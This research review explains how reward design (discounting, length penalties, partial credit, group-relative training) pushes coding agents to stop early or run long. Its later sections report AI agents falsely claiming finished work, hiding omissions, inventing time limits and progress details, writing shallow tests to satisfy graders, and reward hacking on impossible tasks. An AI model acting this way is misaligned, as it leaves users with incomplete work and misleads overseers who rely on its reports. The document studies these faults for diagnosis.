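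Even without partial credit, a discount can favour quick work over reliable work. For example, a careful method might succeed 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens and a hasty one 80% of the time in 500. If success earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9999 per token, the expected discounted reward is 0.81 for the careful method and 0.76 for the hasty one. With a factor of 0.999, it is 0.33 for the careful method and 0.49 for the hasty one.

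Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a mild enough discount does no such harm. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successes take $L$ steps on average, its discounted value is approximately

$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the differences in $p$ outweigh everything else, and length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. The proof covers any finite set of policies, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the task. A developer who uses one factor for many tasks has to set it for the most sensitive of them.

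In one study, researchers discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and only for the tokens the model spent on reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems shortened by 22%, from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. For each model, they reported the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that preserved accuracy in training, so the results show that a harmless discount exists for these tasks, but not that every discount is safe. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts shortened answers further and could reduce accuracy. When the researchers discounted the whole response rather than just the reasoning, the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. They also warn that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, and they use a KL penalty to slow the change.

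### Charges and bonuses for each step

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. The two are nearly the same for attempts that succeed, but they differ for attempts that fail. Discounting leaves a reward of zero unchanged, so a long failure scores no worse than a short one, whereas a penalty per step lowers the score of a long failure more. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of success if it works for another 100 steps and gets nothing if it stops. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, continuing is worth 0.037, so the agent should continue. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, continuing is worth $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, so it should stop. But if the task is certain to succeed after 100 steps, the penalty reduces the reward less, leaving 0.8 instead of 0.37.

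If the reward for the file review is 1 for reading all 80 files and 0 otherwise, a penalty of 0.01 per file leaves a net reward of 0.20 for finishing. With a penalty of 0.02 per file, the total penalty for finishing is 1.60, which exceeds the reward, so the agent should stop before the first file. Neither penalty explains a stop at file 11, because each file the agent reads brings the reward closer and reduces the penalties still to come. The agent would stop there only if it discovered that the job was harder than it had seemed.

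Imitation learning researchers ran into a similar problem. In some methods, a classifier scores each step by how closely it resembles an expert's, and the agent trains on those scores. One common formula makes every score positive, and another makes every score negative. The software implicitly assigned a reward of zero to the end of each attempt, so ending was worse than any step under the first formula and better than any step under the second.

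*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a case with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, earning about 0.30 and 0.48 for the two moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, this route is worth 0.77. An agent that steps back once from the second state to the first earns nothing for that move but then earns the 0.30 again, so its route is worth 1.06. If the rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would be worth about 15. The direct route would be best only if the first move earned less than 0.01.

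A constant positive reward can make an agent appear to have learned its task. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded a simulated hopping robot using an untrained classifier that gave the same positive score for every step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's performance because staying upright kept the attempt going. The always-positive formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, despite 600 expert demonstrations. Negative scores cause the reverse problem, termination bias, in which the agent ends the attempt as soon as it can to avoid further losses. One method produced this bias early in training even though its scores could take either sign, because the classifier could easily tell the agent from the expert and scored most of the agent's steps below zero.

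The algebra shows why the end state matters. A constant $b$ added to each of $T$ steps changes the total by

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows with $T$ if $b$ is positive and falls with $T$ if it is negative. If the end state also earns $b$ at every later step, the total is $b/(1-\gamma)$ whenever the agent stops, and the bias disappears. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore had the classifier learn a score for the end state, after which the arm learned the task.

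Their remedy assumes that an attempt can end in only one way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that there are often several possible endings, only some of which complete the task. A coding agent can end with a finished job, an admission that it is stuck or a false report. A penalty per step favours whichever of these comes soonest, unless a later ending's final score is high enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra steps.

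### How many tokens are worth spending?

Work on a hard question usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson describe this with a saturating curve in which $x$ tokens of work produce quality

$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

Here $M$ is the best quality the model can reach and $k$ sets how quickly it gets there. The agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the quality and pays a price $c$ per token, so it maximises $\alpha M(1 - e^{-kx}) - cx$. One more token is worth $\alpha M k\, e^{-kx}$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives the best budget:

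$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha M k}{c}\right)$$

In training, a length penalty replaces the price. If the grader's score reflects only half of any improvement in quality, the effect is the same as halving $\alpha$. The table uses $M = 1$ and $k = 1$ per thousand tokens, with prices also expressed per thousand tokens.

| Price | Share of quality the grader sees | Best budget (tokens) | Quality |
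|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2,300 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 900 | 0.60 |

Halving the share cuts the budget by about 700 tokens under either penalty, but it does more damage under the higher one because the agent was already stopping where extra tokens still helped a good deal. If the share is no greater than $c/(Mk)$, which is 0.05 for the lower penalty and 0.20 for the higher, the best budget is zero. The same length penalty can therefore be harmless with a good grader and far too strong with a poor one.

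Many tasks also need preparation before any work shows in the result. Sreenivas and Larson represent this with start-up tokens, during which quality stays at zero. These don't change how long the agent works once it has begun, but they can make a task not worth starting. At a price of 0.20, the agent should not start a task that needs more than about 2,400 start-up tokens. If the grader detects only half the quality, the limit falls to about 580.

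To fit the curve, Sreenivas and Larson had six small models answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions without a tight token limit, and counted how many correct answers each had finished at each token count. The fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case. For mathematics, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B comes within 5% of its ceiling after about 800 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 takes about 5,100, of which roughly 1,000 are start-up. The curves don't show how few tokens the same models could need if they were trained to be brief, and the 22% saving from discounting suggests that some of those tokens were unnecessary.

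Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning algorithm choose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets in each of 2,000 rounds, with a different share each round. For the two Llama models, the theory predicted a switch to the larger model at a share of 0.37, and the algorithm switched at 0.41. For most other pairs, the switch came within 10 to 15% of the prediction. One of the algorithm's inputs was the logarithm of the share, which the theory says should matter, so it had some help. Three large language models then made the same choice, given the profit formula and their last 20 results. They tended to choose the larger model at higher shares, as the theory predicts, but all three used fewer tokens than the optimum. Sreenivas and Larson call this preliminary evidence that the choice isn't trivial.

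The agent in this work is a paid service that chooses a model and a budget. The experiments didn't retrain the models, so they don't show that a model trained under a length penalty will settle at $x^*$. Because a buyer has to pay the agent, her best choice is to offer a share of $\sqrt{c/(Mk)}$, about 0.22 at the lower price, and accept quality of 0.78. A larger share would cost her more than it gained. A developer pays out nothing and can give quality its full weight, which raises it to 0.95.

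### Length penalties in group-relative training

Group-relative training can turn a tiny length penalty into a strong incentive. Suppose four attempts all succeed and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens.

| Tokens used | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | −1.34 |

The rewards hardly differ, but dividing by their standard deviation gives the shortest answer a larger advantage than the +1 a correct answer gets when half the attempts in a group fail. A penalty ten times smaller would produce the same advantages. If all four attempts had failed and the penalty applied to them too, the advantages would again be the same, so training would make the quickest failure more likely. On tasks the model can't yet do, it would learn to give up sooner.

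Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined 3,000 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. The model solved 56.8% of the problems on every attempt and 17.4% on none, so on about three quarters of them, only a length term would have made the reward differ between attempts.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that combining length and correctness in one reward causes either a collapse in length on easy tasks or too little reasoning on hard ones. Its method computes the length term separately and applies it only to correct answers, which removes the incentive to fail quickly. This saved up to 60% of tokens on the easier benchmarks while preserving long reasoning on harder problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) is more cautious, adjusting length only on questions where the sampled answers differ clearly in accuracy.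 It argues that models tend to think too long about easy questions and too briefly about hard ones, so no single adjustment suits both.

Another approach is to give each problem its own token budget. In *The Halt Vector*, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, and a single limit for all of them left about 52% of problems with no useful signal. Budgets based on each problem's own correct answers cut this to about 1% in a calculation on stored attempts. In training, however, a simple penalty that didn't depend on the problem did better than every version of the individual budgets, though it shortened reasoning by only 5.9% and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

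*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares several 7-billion-parameter models that had the same starting point. The table gives results for a harder and an easier set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Harder set: accuracy | Harder set: tokens | Easier set: accuracy | Easier set: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| Laser (rewards short answers) | 51.7% | 4,931 | 92.4% | 1,580 |
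| DLER (rewards short answers) | 49.5% | 3,272 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| Standard group-relative training | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| Group relative reward rescaling | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

Laser and DLER used less than half the tokens on the easier set without losing accuracy. On the harder set, their accuracy ended slightly below the starting model's, while standard training gained almost five points. The paper's own method, in the last row, was more accurate than standard training and used fewer tokens, so a length incentive doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, separate teams trained several of these models, so the length term may not explain all the differences between them.

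Many penalties measure length against the model's own recent answers. One formula in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average length of correct answers to the same question, divides by the standard deviation and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An answer of average length scores 0.5, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.73. As answers become shorter, the average falls too, so the penalty keeps favoring shorter answers until the developer weakens it or ends the training. The study compared five methods of length control on one model, and those it could reproduce showed similar relationships between length and performance.

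Length is itself an imperfect proxy for wasted reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that counting tokens penalises a long but necessary argument as heavily as unproductive reasoning of the same length, and tries instead to detect when a model's answer drifts during its reasoning. *APR* (2026) similarly objects that penalties on the whole response can remove steps the model needed.

### A length incentive that nobody intended

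Training can favour particular lengths even when the reward never mentions them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such bias to the way group-relative training averages over tokens. The original method divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so every token in attempt $i$ carries a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ the number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token of a 500-token success gets a push of 0.002, compared with 0.001 in a 1,000-token success. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 500-token failure gets a push of −0.002, compared with only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token failure. Training therefore favours short successes and long failures.

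DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior instruction, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for some of the growth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original method and with a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. With the modified version, answers still became longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers were substantially shorter than under the original method. Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it.

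*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same diagnosis after finding that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. The size of the effect is less certain. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of group-relative training lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212, on only 100 test problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in the original method, where successes and failures roughly balance, but serious in a later variant called GSPO. GSPO keeps the division by length but clips whole answers at a time, which affects many more tokens. Successes then dominate the updates, so answers become steadily shorter. The same reward could therefore produce an agent that rambles when it is stuck or one that grows terse, depending on the training algorithm.

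### Token limits and results that already pass

Every training run has a limit on how much an agent can write, and an unfinished attempt usually scores zero. The limit has no effect on the reward until the agent gets close to it, but then the risk of hitting it can outweigh the benefit of further work. Suppose a draft has a 60% chance of passing, and another round of checks would raise this to 80%. If the checks have a 30% chance of hitting the limit and scoring zero, the agent's overall chance of passing falls to 56%, so it should hand in the draft without them.

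*StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows why developers keep length penalties. Its models reason about decisions before answering, and the penalty applies only beyond a soft token budget. With a 512-token budget, the model reasoned too little. Its reasoning was about half as long, and its accuracy on pairs of related questions was 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of the reasoning traces hadn't finished by the 4,096-token limit, compared with a tenth under a 3,072-token budget.

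An agent may also have reason to stop when tokens are free and no limit is near, because more work can break something. Let $p$ be the chance that the current result passes. Suppose another round of work would repair a failing result with probability $f$ and break a passing one with probability $b$. The extra round raises the expected score only if

$$(1-p)\,f > p\,b$$

which means that $p$ must be below $f/(f+b)$. If the work repairs 30% of failures and breaks 5% of successes, the agent should stop once its chance of passing exceeds 86%.

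That rule is also sensible for the user if the grader is accurate, but a lenient grader makes the agent stop too soon. Suppose the result has a 95% chance of passing the tests but only a 60% chance of being complete, and the same repair and breakage rates apply to both. Another round of work would raise the chance of true completion by 9 percentage points and lower the chance of passing by about 3. To maximize its reward, the agent should therefore stop, although the reward has no term for length or time.

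### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward gives the agent no credit for stopping early, but it can be very hard to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 1% success rate, that happens in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64, and the model learns nothing about the task from those groups.

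Partial credit provides a reward signal, but an agent can collect it without finishing the job. In a job with ten parts, for example, the step penalties might total 0.02 for each of the first nine parts and 0.15 for the last, which is harder. The table shows the reward after subtracting these penalties.

| Reward | Stops after nine parts | Finishes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the whole job | −0.18 | 0.67 |
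| 0.1 for each part | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 for each of the first nine, 0.55 for the last | 0.27 | 0.67 |

If each part of a task earns equal credit, the agent does best by leaving the hard part undone. The last scheme still rewards early progress, but it withholds enough of the reward until the end to make finishing worthwhile. The developer must either know roughly how much effort the last part takes or withhold more than she thinks necessary.

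The potential-based rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described avoid this difficulty because an agent that stops early loses the credit it has accumulated. But they don't help group-relative training when each attempt receives a single score. Without discounting, the bonuses add the same total to every attempt at a task, and subtracting the group's average removes it, so a group of failed attempts still has advantages of zero. To get any benefit, the developer has to credit individual steps, which other researchers also do to guard against reward hacking.

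### Scoring an attempt before it ends

One coding agent may reproduce a bug and find the faulty module before running out of time, while another only browses unrelated files. If neither passes the tests, both score zero. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such attempts in *Before the Rollout Ends* by predicting the final reward from the first part of an attempt.

One training method starts with old attempts whose test results are already known. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the successes with the failures and writes a weighted list of criteria for each task, such as whether the agent located the relevant code or checked for new errors after an edit. In training, each new attempt stops after at most 40 turns. A judge model then scores it against the criteria, and its score is compared with those of the other attempts in its group. The scores don't have to be accurate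 in absolute terms, because an error that affects every attempt in a group equally cancels out. If the judge can't distinguish the attempts in a group, the system discards the group.

The experiment trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and tested it on 200 others, repeating this for three different splits of the tasks.

| Training | Reward | Test tasks solved |
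|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.5% |
| Full attempts | Test results | 49.7% |
| Full attempts, but learning only from the first 40 turns | Test results | 49.8% |
| Attempts of at most 40 turns | Predicted reward | 51.6% |

Training on predicted rewards used 52.7% fewer tokens, partly because attempts averaged 37 turns instead of 60. It also wasted fewer groups. With test results as the reward, 34.3% of groups had identical scores throughout, while only 9.9% were discarded with the judge. The token saving excludes the compute needed to run the old attempts to the end and test them. The 1.9-point lead is also uncertain because the reported error margins of about one point cover only noise in testing, not variation between training runs.

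For an attempt that would have run past turn 40, this reward can't depend on whether the agent finishes, when it stops or what it reports. The model nevertheless solved more tasks when it worked to the end. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the importance of early decisions. The model's choices were less predictable in the first 40 turns than in the next 40, and agents seldom abandoned a wrong theory about the cause of a bug. When test results supplied the reward, learning from only the first 40 turns also worked as well as learning from whole attempts. So the experiment is good evidence about how to teach an agent to begin a task, but it hardly tests how to teach one when to stop.

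The predicted reward is also an imprecise proxy. When two attempts had different test results, the judge scored the successful one higher 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because tests can miss good intermediate work and a promising start can still end badly. But others may be, and the training runs were too short to show what an agent would learn from the judge's errors.

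A system outside the agent can use the same kind of prediction to decide how long the agent works. Yao and colleagues had a judge compare unfinished attempts, continue the most promising and abandon any continuation that scored worse than the point it started from. With Nemotron 3 Ultra and stages of 20 turns, this method solved 64.8% of the tasks. The best rival method solved 63.4%, but it had to complete all eight attempts before choosing one and used more than six times as many tokens.

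## Why do agents stop early and say they have finished?

An agent that works without supervision has to judge when a task is complete. It can stop too soon or carry on too long, and researchers have measured both faults, though in different models and on different kinds of task.

### Early stops on large projects

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a coding-agent benchmark from ByteDance and several universities, gives an agent an empty workspace and a requirements document of about 18,800 tokens, from which it must write a complete Python library. Each of the 104 tasks corresponds to a real library, and the score is the share of that library's own tests that the new code passes. The agent can't see those tests, has no limit on turns, and gets no human help after the opening instruction.

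The benchmark records an early stop when the agent calls a "finish" tool before turn 100. It records a non-finish when the agent never calls the tool, either because it is waiting for a user's answer or because the session times out.

| Model | Early stops | Non-finishes | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
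| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |

All three models date from 2025, so these rates describe that generation and not current models.

An agent could finish a small library before the arbitrary cutoff of turn 100, but only one of Qwen3-Thinking's 104 libraries passed every test. At least 50 of its 51 early stops therefore left something missing or broken. In each of them the agent had signalled that the job was done, and that claim was false whether or not the model could have detected the problem.

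It's less clear that more work would have helped. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, far more than either Claude model, and passed only 22.7% of the tests. Raising the cap on Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns from 50 to 200 improved its score, but raising it further hardly helped.

GPT-5 mostly failed in another way. It set up part of the library and then asked whether to proceed, with nobody there to answer. This is premature stopping, but unlike the agent in the 80-file case, GPT-5 didn't claim to have finished. A user at a keyboard would have typed "yes" and lost a few seconds. The 84.5% therefore reflects a habit suited to conversation more than any reluctance to work.

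*NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that Qwen3-Thinking stops early because its reasoning makes it confident in code it hasn't run. The tool counts loosely fit this explanation. The model made 2.3 edits for every command it ran, compared with 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, and it never used the task-tracking tool. Nobody tested the explanation directly, for example by making the model run its code before finishing.

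### Carrying on after the work is right

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measures how long an agent fixing a bug keeps working after its code is first correct. The researchers saved the code after every step and, when the run was over, ran the benchmark's official tests on each distinct version. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't affect what it did. If the first correct version appears at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the termination lag is $S - F$, and its share of the run is $(S-F)/S$.

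They applied this to five models, two agent frameworks and three sets of bugs. The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

The agents' first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct fix, depending on the model and the set of bugs. The agents spent most of their later steps checking (48% to 63%) and looking around the code (15% to 29%).

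In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent kept editing, broke it, and submitted the broken version. Fixes were least stable when Laguna-XS.2 worked on a set of bugs in nine programming languages. It kept its fix intact in only 61% of runs, broke and repaired it in 31%, and left it broken in 8%.

The extra steps in these figures may still have been useful, because the agent couldn't know that its fix was right, and checking could have revealed a mistake. The lag covers only runs that already had a correct fix, so it includes the steps that checking added to those runs but leaves out the wrong fixes that checking caught in others. The threshold for stopping is $f/(f+b)$, where $f$ is how often further work repairs a wrong result and $b$ is how often it breaks a right one. Cim and colleagues supply a rough range for $b$. If the remaining work would repair 30% of wrong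 fixes, an agent that breaks 1% of right ones should continue until it is 97% sure, and an agent that breaks 8% should stop at 79%.

A large penalty for each step should shorten runs on both whole libraries and small bugs. Stopping early on libraries and late on bugs looks more like poor judgment about whether the task is finished. This evidence is only suggestive, because no model appears in both studies. The tasks also differ in how easily the agent can check its work, since only a bug fix comes with an existing program to run.

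### One expert's account of skipped work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily for work that no test can grade. On large, loosely specified tasks, he found that Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Its closing message was often a long list of things it had done, sometimes with tick marks, which implied that nothing was missing. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was likely to make a mistake and no program could easily check the result.

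In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. In its summary the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

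He found this typical. When asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model would immediately answer that it had not. So it could work out that the job was incomplete, but its report didn't mention this.

Telling the model to be thorough had little effect. Greenblatt then added a checklist for it to follow before stopping, and a script that kept it running until it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed the checklist. Sometimes it wrote the sentence without having completed the checklist. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would cite time limits that didn't exist or describe the gap as future work. It responded much better to a hint from a human user. Splitting the job into smaller tasks helped, as did sending a fresh agent to do whatever the last one had left out. Greenblatt estimates that, where the problems were worst, measures tailored to them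 resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

Greenblatt uses the term apparent-success-seeking for a model's general tendency, across many kinds of task, to try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He attributes most of it to a jumble of motives that led to high scores in training, and he doesn't think it reflects a hidden plan. He blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

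He gives few counts, and he notes that his usage is unusual. He runs agents unsupervised for long periods on problems near the limit of what they can do, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see less of this. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. He credits most of the improvement to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), which holds a million tokens instead of 200,000. He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had also moved to tasks that made cheating more likely. Looking a year ahead, he gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced on comparably demanding work, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone.

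### What the developers report

Anthropic calls this behaviour "agentic laziness". Its system card, or safety report, for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (July 2026), defines the term as stopping work prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Greenblatt cites in the Redwood Research post, gives a rate for a behavior related to stopping early. On tasks that were impossible to complete, the model hacked its reward about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. This figure is relevant to false claims but not to laziness, since no further work could have completed those tasks.

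According to a commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a case in which Mythos Preview falsely reported progress on a subtask that had never started. When the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and warned that checking on the work would only delay it. This goes further than the omissions Greenblatt described, because the model answered a direct question falsely.

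### Claude Code in early 2026

Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code recorded a decline over time. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) reports that the audit covered nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of the model's reasoning. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's team also had a script that detected when the agent stopped too soon, asked for needless permission or denied responsibility for a problem. The script detected no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

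These sessions come from one team, and the count depends on what the team wrote its script to catch. In a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, *Issue* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed one suspected cause. He said a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from users but hadn't reduced it. Hiding the reasoning would affect any measure based on visible reasoning, but not the number of times the agent read code.

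Anthropic later acknowledged three faults, all in the software around the model, according to Willison's (2026) summary of its report. One began on 26 March, when Anthropic started clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. Anthropic wrote that Claude went on working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", which users experienced as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The faulty change had passed human review, automated review and unit tests.

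This bug can't explain the whole decline, because Laurenzo's script began catching problems more than two weeks before the bug appeared. The lower default effort setting and the attempt to make the model more concise could each plausibly make an agent read less before editing.

If Anthropic is right that the model wasn't at fault, the decline happened without any new training, so the rewards hadn't changed. A user who sees an agent get lazier from one month to the next therefore can't conclude that the developer has started rewarding laziness. Rewards still matter, because a lower effort setting works only if the model has learned to do less at that setting.

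### Telling the explanations apart

Software faults explain some changes over time, but the agents in the other accounts stopped early without any known software fault. Several explanations remain, and each suggests a different fix.

| Explanation | What should reduce early stopping |
|---|---|
| Grading rewarded the agent for skipping what might visibly fail | Retraining with a grader that finds omissions |
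| The agent aims at a shallow check that it has guessed | Convincing the agent that the check is thorough |
| Length penalties or context limits made continuing costly | Retraining without the penalty, or with more room |
| The agent has learned reflexes that ignore its situation | Retraining on similar tasks, but not new information |
| The agent can't do the remaining work | Greater skill or an easier task |

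Some of these explanations can be true together; for example, a poor grader may have produced a reflex. Retraining experiments can identify what in training caused the behaviour, and changing the agent's beliefs or situation can show what form the behaviour now takes.

**Skipping what might visibly fail.** Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out the parts where they might obviously fail, and for not mentioning it. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader deducts one point for a part that visibly fails and one point for an omission, but notices an unmentioned omission only 20% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting the part right loses 0.5 points on average by trying, 0.2 by skipping it silently and a full point by admitting that it skipped it. In general, with a probability $p$ of success and a probability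 $q$ that the grader notices an omission, trying scores better only if

$$p > 1 - q$$

which here means a chance of success above 80%. This reward favours both halves of what Greenblatt saw, the missing work and the silence about it. It also predicts that if two parts are equally long and equally difficult, the agent will skip the one that is harder to check. An experimenter could test this without access to the training.

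While training large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests of their own, and end the task as soon as those tests passed. Fu compares this with an example from DeepMind in which an agent first writes a test checking that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a program that always returns an empty list.

Fu doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the agent doesn't alter tests or exploit a loophole. Under the broader definition, which includes exploiting any flaw in the grader, it is reward hacking whenever the real check is as shallow as the agent guessed. If the check is thorough, the agent simply fails.

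If an agent skips work because it guesses that the check won't catch it, changing its beliefs about the check should change how much it skips, whereas a habit of skipping would persist. Højmark and colleagues could test this well with their method by training one copy of a model on documents describing graders that inspect every item, training another on documents describing graders that sample a few, and comparing how much of an 80-file job each copy does. The failure of Greenblatt's instructions to be thorough is weak evidence against guessing, since an agent given such instructions may still not expect anyone to look.

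Fu also cites OpenAI's estimates that GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of representative real conversations, and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. If early stopping is much more common than that in ordinary use, explicit suspicion of a test can't explain most of it. But an agent could also guess how closely a real user will check its work.

Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled up. Greenblatt suggests that continuing may have been risky in training if the software cut off long attempts or was bad at compaction (summarising earlier work to make room). He also suggests a length penalty as a possible cause. Under the token-budget model, a length penalty does the most damage where the grader detects the smallest share of the improvement, so it could also make an agent neglect parts of a task that are hard to check.

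The context window's limit can't fully explain why Opus 4.6 stopped early, since it tended to stop after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens with much of the window unused. It may have learned when to stop from training under a tighter limit. To distinguish stopping because of the window from skipping difficult parts, an experimenter could give an agent the same task twice, once with an empty window and once with a window half full of irrelevant text. An agent that responds to the window would stop earlier in the task on the second run, whereas one that avoids difficult parts would leave out the same parts both times. Mentioning a limit may itself have an effect, because Greenblatt found that models given a budget used it as an excuse to stop.

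An employee of an AI laboratory, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted most of Greenblatt's description and said the problems were more common than they had thought. But they attributed the problems to "learned heuristics". On this view, models follow rules of thumb that work well where results are easy to verify, make only a superficial effort elsewhere, and overstate what they have done without any strategy behind it. The employee considered this less alarming than the misalignment many people had feared, such as models working to subvert their own training, and noted that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked.

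Greenblatt conceded in his answer that models usually admit mistakes. He was less sure about concealment, which he suspects is partly intentional, and he pointed out that some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly consistently about how to satisfy their graders. He and the employee disagree more about how reassuring the situation is than about what the models do. The employee had thought it fairly plausible that models this capable would pursue reward strategically, and was reassured that they didn't. Greenblatt learned little from the absence of scheming, because he had put its chance at this level of capability at about 2%.

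A reflex should persist even when it no longer brings any benefit. The excuses about non-existent time limits and the false claim to have completed the checklist fit this, since both came after Greenblatt had made plain what he wanted. The model was also readier to act on a hint from a human than on an AI reviewer's complaint. This fits less well, because the behaviour depends on who is asking, though a reflex could be specific enough to include that distinction. To test whether the agent has reflexes or pursues approval, an experimenter would need situations unlike any in training. There, an agent that pursues approval would find new ways to get it, while an agent with reflexes would repeat the old ones.

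Some agents stop because they can't do any better. *NL2Repo-Bench* let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see all the tests in advance, and the model passed 59.4% of them instead of 40.2%. The number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Knowing what to aim at and being able to check its work removed about a third of the model's shortfall. The other two thirds remained, which suggests that the model lacked the skill to do better.

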